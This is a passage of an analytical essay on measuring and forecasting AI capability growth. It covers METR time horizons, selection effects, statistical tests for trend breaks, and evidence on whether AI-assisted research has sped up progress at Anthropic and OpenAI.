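METR replaced its original task suite in January 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the horizons of seven models on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling on the original suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the revised one.

This could account for most of the difference between METR's two doubling times for models since 2023. Dividing the original figure of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137, close to the revised figure of 131. The comparison can't show which suite measures progress better, but a forecaster who joined old results to new ones without adjusting them could mistake the change of suite for faster progress.

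Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 models measured on both suites.

Driver-based models can also go wrong here, though the error is harder to see. The earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 each year assumed a k of 0.45 and a horizon growing 3.3-fold a year. On a suite that stretches the scale by a factor of 1.206, the horizon grows 4.2-fold a year. A forecaster who combines that growth with the old k would conclude that methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year. Multiplying k by 1.206 as well brings the estimate back to 3.5.

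A new k would be hard to estimate, though. Costa's record covers 62 AI systems, and only seven have both a training compute figure and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have compute figures but no horizons. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have horizons but 19 lack compute figures, including every one from 2026. The record is a selected sample, but the gap falls in the period when forecasters most need to know whether k has changed. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results, and errors in shared tasks or methods would affect all 52.

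### Which models reach the chart

METR's filter for record-setting models tends to select lucky results, and this bias grows as measurements get noisier. METR's measurements became noisier as models approached the limit of what the test could measure, so the filter can make the trend line steeper as well as higher.

If three models have the same true horizon and independent measurement errors, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. It would typically be about 37% too long with errors as large as those for Claude Opus 4.5, and about 75% too long with errors as large as those for Opus 4.6. That difference alone would add a third of a doubling to the trend. The real bias is probably smaller, because METR gives the models many of the same tasks and their errors are partly shared.

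Release timing also affects the measured trend. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 and came out two months later. If Anthropic had waited another four months, the same two models would have implied a doubling time of six months instead of two. A fit to many models averages out these differences in timing, but a fit to the last four or five may not. This is mainly a problem for forecasts fitted to dates alone, since the link between compute and capability doesn't depend on release dates.

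METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon estimate.

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, goes further, arguing that the exponential trend is close to a tautology. METR mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and it tests them on the kind of work that developers are trying to improve. Under the logistic formula, the essay argues, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. This is partly right, because if a suite's tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each extra task solved multiplies the horizon by a similar amount. But the formula contains no dates. If developers took twice as long to produce a model that solved the next task, the doubling time would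 also double, so the steady pace is still an empirical finding.

Selection can affect the questions as well as the models. Designers who want a benchmark to last often discard questions that current models can already answer. Suppose an older and a newer model can each answer half the questions in a pool, and 80% of the questions the older model can answer are ones the newer model can answer too. If the designers discard everything the older model can answer, it scores 0% on the remaining questions and the newer model scores 20%, even though the two are equally capable. An index that combines many such benchmarks, like the ECI, could pick up a little false progress from each one, whether the forecaster plots it against dates or compute.

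### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

Correcting all these errors would still leave Lewis's objection that capability has no scale with equal steps. Consider four models, released a year apart, with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. With a slope of 1, METR's formula also gives their chances of completing a one-hour task:

| Model | Horizon | Doublings since the first model | Chance of completing a one-hour task |
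|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 67% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 80% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 89% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, with yearly gains of one, two and four. It is steady when measured in doublings, and it is slowing down when measured by success on one-hour tasks, where the yearly gains are 17, 13 and 9 percentage points. The models are in the same order in every column, and nothing in the results shows on which scale equal steps represent equal gains in capability. On this view, the claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before has no meaning until someone specifies a scale.

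The usual reply is that a forecast only has to predict the measured quantity, such as the horizon. Forecasters can also choose between scales by checking which one gives straight lines that continue. If the last step in the table repeats, the next model's horizon would be 12 hours if steps are measured in hours, and 16 hours if they are measured in doublings. METR's data up to March 2025 fit doublings better.

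That reply is enough to defend a forecast of horizons, but it doesn't support the further claim that AI's usefulness, or its contribution to research, has sped up by the same factor. Driver-based models have the same limitation, because k is also measured in units of the score.

Forecasters may still be able to tell a kink in the scale from a real change in progress. A kink should make models seem to speed up at about the same score, whenever they reach it, while a real change should make models with very different scores improve faster from about the same date. Comparing leading models with smaller ones that reach the same scores a year or two later could help separate the two explanations, though not cleanly, since smaller developers also tend to adopt new methods late.

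## How is a trend break tested for, and what can so few data points show?

Random scatter can make a steady trend look as if it has changed pace, even when the scale is sound. Economists have developed formal tests to distinguish a real change from scatter, though mostly for series much longer than any in AI.

### A change at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the best-known test in 1960. It compares a single line with a version that may change on a date chosen in advance. For each version, the forecaster adds up the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line, a total called the residual sum of squares (RSS), and then calculates

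F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − p)].

RSS₁ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and RSS₂ is the same quantity for the version with a break. There are n results, the break adds q coefficients, and the version with the break has p coefficients in total. The numerator is the improvement in fit per added coefficient, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. A large F means the break improves the fit more than extra coefficients usually would by chance.

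Here are ten invented scores, one per quarter:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 104 | 106 | 109 | 111 | 114 | 118 | 123 | 124 | 128 | 132 |

The best-fitting single line rises 3.2 points a quarter and has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 8.35. Fitting two lines that meet at quarter 4 lowers the RSS to 3.88. The first line rises 2.4 points a quarter and the second rises 3.5, so progress seems to have sped up by more than 40%.

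The scores follow a single line with no break, 100 plus 3 points a quarter, with errors of 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 2. The two-slope line was bound to fit at least as well as the single line, because its two slopes can be equal, and any scatter lets it fit better.

Because the lines must meet, the break adds one coefficient, and F is (8.35 − 3.88) / (3.88 / 7), or about 8.1. (Chow's original version also lets the level jump, so it adds two coefficients.) For a date chosen in advance, an F above 5.6 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so the test would give a false positive here.

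### When nobody knows the date

Quarter 4 was picked after the fact, though, because it gave the best fit of the six dates that leave at least three points on each side, counting the meeting point in both. The F values for quarters 3 to 8 are 5.0, 8.1, 6.3, 2.8, 0.9 and 1.6. The largest of six values is more likely to be high by chance than the value for a single date chosen in advance, so the threshold for significance has to be higher.

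In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed using the largest F, but forecasters had no proper threshold for it until Donald Andrews published tables in 1993. In a long series with one coefficient that might change, F must exceed about 8.7 if the search covers the middle 70% of dates, compared with 3.8 for a single known date. For ten points, a crude but safe correction is to divide the 5% significance level by six, the number of candidate dates, which raises the threshold from 5.6 to about 13. The F for the invented break is well below that.

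Andrews's figures don't strictly apply to a short series with a trend. A forecaster can instead simulate thousands of series that have no break, search each one for its best break date, and count how often the resulting F is at least as large as the F from the real data.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure can test for one break, then look for another within each of the resulting segments. With only 15 or 20 AI models, the segments soon contain too few points to give meaningful slopes.

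A break date counts as known only if it comes from outside the data. September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, may not qualify, even though the release is an outside event, because many people looked for an explanation only after noticing that the trend had bent. Choosing an event to match a visible bend is also a way of searching the data for a break date.

### Putting a price on extra parameters

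Information criteria charge each curve for its complexity. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + k log n

Here k is the number of parameters, and a lower total is better. In the invented example, the two-slope line's better fit lowers its total by 10 × log(8.35/3.88), or 7.7 units. Its two extra parameters, the second slope and the break date, add 4 units under AIC and 4.6 under BIC. The two-slope line therefore has the lower total under both criteria, even though the break is false.

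AIC penalizes extra parameters too little in small samples, and the standard correction increases the penalty steeply. With ten points, the penalty for the same two parameters is 15 units instead of 4, and the single line has a clearly better score.

Epoch AI used AIC and BIC, where lower is better, to look for a break in the ECI with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible break dates on the 17 models that had set records. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. That fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a single line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the fit with a break scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

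An AIC gap of 5.2 corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the break, but the small-sample correction cuts that ratio to about 2. The same figures imply an F statistic of about 10, slightly above Andrews's critical value of 8.7. A break is more likely than not on this evidence alone, but a cautious forecaster would want more evidence.

The range of plausible breaks is also wide. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

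### A single break can look like a random walk

Break tests also affect the choice between shocks that fade and shocks that persist. Unit-root tests try to settle that question directly. The most common, the Dickey–Fuller test, fits

y(t) − y(t−1) = a + bt + ρy(t−1) + n(t).

If shocks fade, an unusually high result tends to be followed by a smaller rise as the series returns to its line, so ρ is negative. If shocks persist, the series does not return to its line, and ρ is zero. The test assumes a random walk and rejects it only if the estimate of ρ is clearly negative. With 25 observations, the estimate must be about 3.6 standard errors below zero, compared with about 1.7 in an ordinary one-sided test.

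Perron showed in 1989 that a single break can make this test give the wrong result. Suppose a series stays close to a steady line for years, shifts once, and then stays just as close to a new line. If one line is fitted to the whole period, the values stay on one side of it for years at a time. Shocks that never fade would produce a similar pattern, so the test fails to reject a random walk even though only one shock was permanent.

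Perron re-examined 14 long US economic series that earlier researchers had mostly classed as random walks. After allowing for a single break at the crash of 1929, he rejected the random walk for 11 of them. Critics objected that he had picked 1929 after seeing the data. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Andrews estimated the break date from the data and used a stricter threshold for rejection to account for this. They rejected the random walk for fewer series.

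If a forecaster mistakes a trend with one break for a random walk, the forecast's error bands will widen too fast. Unit-root tests are unlikely to prevent this mistake, because AI series are short and the tests assume regular intervals, but developers release models irregularly. A series of record scores also never falls, which hides some of the returns to the trend line that the tests look for.

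### Predicting results the curve has not seen

A more direct check is to backtest each curve. In expanding-window validation, the forecaster repeats the backtest as the early period grows. Applied to the ten invented scores, with the break date chosen afresh each time, it gives these typical errors (root mean square) on the next two scores:

| Fitted to | Single line | Two-slope line |
|---|---|---|
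| First 6 scores | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| First 7 scores | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| First 8 scores | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The single line predicts better on average, which is the right result, but it does worse in two of the three rounds. The single line's overall lead depends on quarter 7, when a score that was high by chance, 123, caused the two-slope line to predict 127 and 132 next. The actual scores were 124 and 128. Validation guards against overfitting better than in-sample error does, but with so few points, one result can still decide which line ranks first.

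### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough public test of this kind. The April report covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. For each measure it compares eight curves, in which y is capability and t is time since the first observation:

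| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break (BIC decides) | A possible change on a date chosen by the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c log t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
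| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability on a finite date |

Since time horizons enter as logarithms, even the single line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means something much faster.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check whether the choice of models was creating the result. One version used only models that set a record on release. Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the best score flat until a better model appeared and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version keeps a cluster of releases from looking like faster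 progress.

The first training windows ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the measure. Epoch AI scored predictions at several forecast horizons but decided beforehand that six months would be the main one, which removed the temptation to report whichever horizon gave the most striking result.

It then checked whether each winner still ranked first after dropping one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in a daily series. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal significance test.

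Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the broad result held under all four ways of preparing the data. Across those three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the report doesn't settle on a precise growth rate.

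WeirdML was the only measure for which a single line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If that is why WeirdML showed no acceleration, the speed-up is narrower than the other measures suggest. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

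The three positive results also overlap, so they should count for less than three independent confirmations. They cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the ECI also draws on METR's horizons and FrontierMath. The validation windows overlap too. Only three separate six-month periods fit between June 2024, when the first ECI window ended, and April 2026.

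The best-fitting curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because no developer had released such a model yet. Separating reasoning models from the rest describes what happened well, but nobody could have used that split to predict the break.

### How much depends on GPT-4

The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much. In the Epoch AI data from September 2026, the slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is fitted to ten records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. No model in that series beat GPT-4 for almost a year. Without GPT-4, the other nine records lie almost exactly on a line that rises 10.8 points a year, and the slope for reasoning models is about 1.3 times the non-reasoning slope instead of 2.2 times.

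The acceleration still appears when GPT-4 is removed, since the data going back to 2021 also show slower progress before 2024, but its apparent timing changes. On that reading, non-reasoning models would have sped up in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and the break Epoch AI found in April 2024 would be real.

The April date could also result from the test's requirement that the two lines meet, which kept it from representing a sudden jump. The September 2026 lines are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. The steeper line, extended backwards, meets the other in about February 2024. A real jump at that release would therefore lead a test that joins the lines to place the break earlier, at roughly the date the search found. Ten records are too few to tell which explanation is right.

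### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February for a slowdown instead. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a model with two sources of progress:

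h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Here h is the time horizon, "base" is the ability of a model without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that lack it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. Each ability follows its own S-curve over time. The two abilities multiply, so their growth rates roughly add, and a new technology can keep the total rising while an old one levels off. The total may look like a steady exponential even though both abilities will eventually level off.

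They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened. Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was also plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous one of their own.

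Ge and colleagues had weak statistical evidence for their curves. They compared the models' errors on the same data used to fit them, and the typical error was 5 minutes for the simple S-curve, 14 for the two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential. As they acknowledge, the two-part model has more parameters, which helps it fit those data.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162-minute horizon adds about 1,050 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon by a factor of two adds less than 30. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which treat equal percentage errors alike.

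Another result in the same comparison shows that these numbers are weak evidence about the shape of the trend. Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for both base and reasoning ability, and the typical miss was 54 minutes. That was worse than METR's plain exponential, even though their version includes it as a special case (γ₂ = 0) and so should be able to fit at least as well. It did worse because they fitted it to passes and fails on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons.

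Later results went against both S-curves. The simple curve had its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models METR had tested had horizons of about 100 minutes. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data, and METR put its horizon at 289 minutes on the same task suite, although the interval around that estimate included values below 200.

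The two-part model held up a little longer. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of just under six hours in July 2026, when the two-part forecast would begin to flatten. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were still doubling every few months. METR had added longer tasks by then, so the figures are not fully comparable, but if horizons had nearly plateaued, they should have hardly grown on either set of tasks.

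Ge and colleagues allowed for this outcome by saying that progress would flatten unless another breakthrough arrived. This makes their general idea hard to refute, because adding a third S-curve can account for any continued growth. The specific dates they predicted were testable and have turned out to be wrong.

An eventual ceiling remains possible. In the simple logistic model, the percentage by which the horizon falls short of a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 30% of the ceiling, the horizon is 30% shorter than the exponential predicts, which is still only about the size of the measurement error for Claude Opus 4.5. One model's result would therefore give little evidence of a ceiling until the horizon was quite close to it.

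### Jump, new slope or continuous acceleration

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four on a known date. METR measures eight models in the 18 months before that date and eight in the 18 months after, and their horizons scatter independently around each period's trend line by 0.4 natural-log units. An ordinary test then has only about an even chance of detecting this large change in slope.

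Waiting longer improves the chance of detecting a new slope more than testing more models does. Doubling the number of models raises that chance to about 80%, while spreading the original 16 models over twice as long raises it to about 98%, because the gap between the two trends has more time to grow.

Those figures assume independent errors, but errors in AI data are correlated because models share training methods and test tasks. In the ECI, an error in estimating one benchmark's difficulty also affects many models' scores. If neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, 15 results carry about as much information about the average level as five independent ones. A new statistical model for the index, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, should give better estimates of this uncertainty, but it won't add data points.

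The existing ECI data are enough to reject a one-off jump with no change in slope. A 4.7-point jump in September 2024, followed by growth at the old rate of 6 points a year, would have put the record at about 148 in June 2026. The actual record was 162.5. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the old slope to 10.8 points a year, but the prediction is still only about 156, below the 90% interval for the record-holder, Claude Fable 5.

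A new slope is much harder to distinguish from continuous acceleration. Suppose the ECI rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more. A smooth quadratic curve can follow that path with a typical gap of 0.6 points, half the scatter of the reasoning records around their own line. With only a dozen or so models, no test could reliably tell the two apart. But their forecasts differ by about 6 points after one year and more than 15 after two.

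The later data fit a new slope better than continuous acceleration, at least on this index. Epoch AI found that the record rose in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, across 13 models, whereas acceleration should have bent it upwards. But over shorter stretches, the estimated slope depends on which model the stretch starts with. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5, the record rose at 18 points a year. Starting from GPT-5, released two months earlier, the rate is 15 points a year.

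Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the METR report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of public models alone could also fit a one-off jump, and only the unreleased models are clear evidence against one.

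The same tests could show whether the elasticity k has changed if the forecaster fits capability to compute instead of dates. But only seven systems in Costa's record have both a compute figure and a horizon. A Chow test on those seven would estimate four coefficients, leaving three degrees of freedom. F would then have to exceed 9.6, even if the forecaster had chosen the date in advance.

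## When AI progress sped up, was compute the cause?

We can't yet test directly whether the elasticity k has changed, but AI developers have released other evidence about why progress sped up in 2024, and why it seems to have sped up again since late 2025. If compute growth also sped up at those times, a driver-based model could have predicted the changes. Otherwise, a forecaster who tracked compute would have been as surprised as one who extrapolated from dates alone.

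### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the pace of progress rose by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI, and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Around that time, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model) increased. Epoch AI points out that these changes overlap but are not identical. Because they arrived over the same few months, a trend line can't separate their effects.

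Pretraining, at least, can be ruled out as the main cause. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
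|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 was much larger and had a clearly lower loss, but it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. A forecast based on pretraining compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

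Compute for reinforcement learning is a more plausible cause. On one view, progress sped up because reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of the training budget, was catching up with pretraining in scale.

If reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows 100-fold a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, the two are equal after about 17 months. Total training compute is then roughly twice what it would have been if reinforcement learning had stayed at 1%. A doubling is only six months of growth at the usual rate, so the catch-up would be easy to miss on a chart of total compute. With k at 0.45, a driver-based model would predict that the extra doubling lengthens time horizons by 37%, spread over those 17 months.

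Catching up can raise capability only once, after which progress should return to its old slope from a higher starting point. That hasn't happened so far. The ECI record kept rising in a straight line until June 2026, almost two years after the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's internal scores then rose even faster. The catch-up explanation could still be right if another cause took over as the first one faded, but outsiders can't tell when the catching up ended because developers don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

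### Are higher running costs buying the gains?

Models that reason for longer also cost more to run, so some of the apparent progress might come from spending more on each task. Developers and their customers can't keep increasing that spending forever.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this explanation. A commenter on the essay suggests checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do.

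The comparison makes sense because longer tasks are worth more. If the horizon and the cost of running a model on a task of that length both double every four months, AI's cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same. But if AI starts at 3% of the human cost and its running costs double every two months while the horizon still doubles every four, its cost relative to a human's doubles every four months. AI would then be as expensive as the human after about 20 months, so progress that depends on such fast-rising spending would soon stop being useful.

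Passing this test would show that the trend is affordable, but not that the extra spending had no effect. A model limited to last year's budget might still do much worse. But some of the gains in 2024 came without long reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three points more than its predecessor without using an extended chain of reasoning.

### Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

The best evidence about the second speed-up comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and records of how efficient Anthropic's methods had become, and they interviewed about 15 staff.

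METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. A more precise estimate comes from the AECI, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A straight line fitted to the earlier scores would have been about 11 months behind after one year, or 6 to 22 months behind at the ends of the interval.

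The Indian Express reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so a forecast based only on it would not have predicted faster progress and would have been just as far behind as the straight line.

Kaplan's figures fit this account. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far less. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 in 2023. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from that level, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 by March 2026, at least 13 times the compute of most of these Claude models. The comparison is loose because the trend covers only the largest training runs, and Anthropic's largest models may have used 10^26 operations or more.

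METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else multiplied it by 1.15. The AI Futures Project calculated a similar 1.7-fold effect of AI from the same investigation. AI's contribution seems to have grown over the year, since METR thought that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

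Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom does research on its own. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

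### How far to trust the estimate

METR gave two reasons why the 1.9-fold estimate might be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than its rate in that period, the speed-up falls from 1.9-fold to 1.5-fold. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

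The estimated speed-up had also been rising. Anthropic's documents put it at 1.5-fold or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and then at 1.7-fold for Haiku 5.5, as thezvi recounts. METR reached 1.9-fold by adding unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Since these estimates come from the same company and largely the same index, they don't confirm one another. They do show how much the estimate depends on the latest few models, which outsiders usually can't see. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the speed-up under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

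Readers can check very little of the evidence about causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

The redactions make the 80% figure harder to check than the 1.9 figure. The public report includes the benchmark trend, but readers have to rely mostly on METR's judgement about how to separate AI's help from other causes. That judgement was difficult even with full access, because METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Its view of what might hold progress back also changed several times during the investigation.

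### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward. The company tests each model on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. It reports log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the recent model.

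In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is so large partly because the loss had been falling so slowly before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the company's progress in that time came from reasoning and reinforcement learning. If its loss had fallen by 0.044 a year, which is still slow, the same improvement in 2026 would count as a 3.5-fold speed-up.

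From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the average fall was only about 0.04 a year, so some of the drop in 2026 may be progress that OpenAI had put off while it worked on reasoning.

Steady growth in compute could explain the size of the whole fall, but not its timing. In the scaling law given earlier, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute. At fourfold growth a year, that would take 2.6 years, and OpenAI had more than three. But the exponent is only an illustration, and a floor above zero would raise the compute needed. Steady growth should also have lowered the loss steadily, by a little less each year. If OpenAI held back its largest pretraining runs until new data centres were ready, compute could explain the timing too. To predict that timing, a forecaster would have needed the compute figure for each model.

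OpenAI credits the 2026 drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automation playing a smaller part. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. METR's explanation for Anthropic gives AI a much larger role and gives no role to faster growth in training compute. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI's is about how well its models predict code before any further training, while METR's is about how well Anthropic's finished models do on benchmarks.

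### Objections to the loss record

One objection is that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into fragments for the model to predict. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o. If it splits the same code into 10% fewer fragments, a model that predicts the code equally well would have about 11% more loss per fragment, and its score would go from 0.90 to 1.00. This would hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early trend look too flat. It would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but a change made in 2024 couldn't cause a drop that started two years later.

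The test set is also small, and the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi considers this possible but doubts it. A model could do better on OpenAI's code just because its training data included more similar code. As an example of training data distorting the measure, OpenAI notes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor indicator of their general ability.

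With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so familiarity with OpenAI's own codebase probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. But this one result doesn't show when the decline began.

The bigger limitation is that loss leaves out much of what forecasters want to predict. Measured by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, even though they were 22 AECI points apart. The relationship between loss and capability may also change as models approach the lowest possible loss, whose value nobody knows. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly there, but expects each small reduction to bring a larger gain in capability. A forecaster who used loss as the driver would need an elasticity that increases as loss falls.

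### Does effective compute rescue the driver-based model?

In response to the Anthropic result, people who favour driver-based models can argue that raw training compute was the wrong driver because it leaves out better methods. Effective compute, which includes them, did speed up.

This is true, but largely because of how algorithmic progress is calculated. It is the growth in effective compute that physical compute doesn't account for, so when capability speeds up and compute doesn't, the estimate of effective compute must speed up too. With k at 0.45, the earlier trend implied that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 each year. If horizons start to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale while compute growth stays the same, that factor must rise to 50. The model fits the new data perfectly, but the factor of 50 is derived from the speed-up it is supposed to explain.

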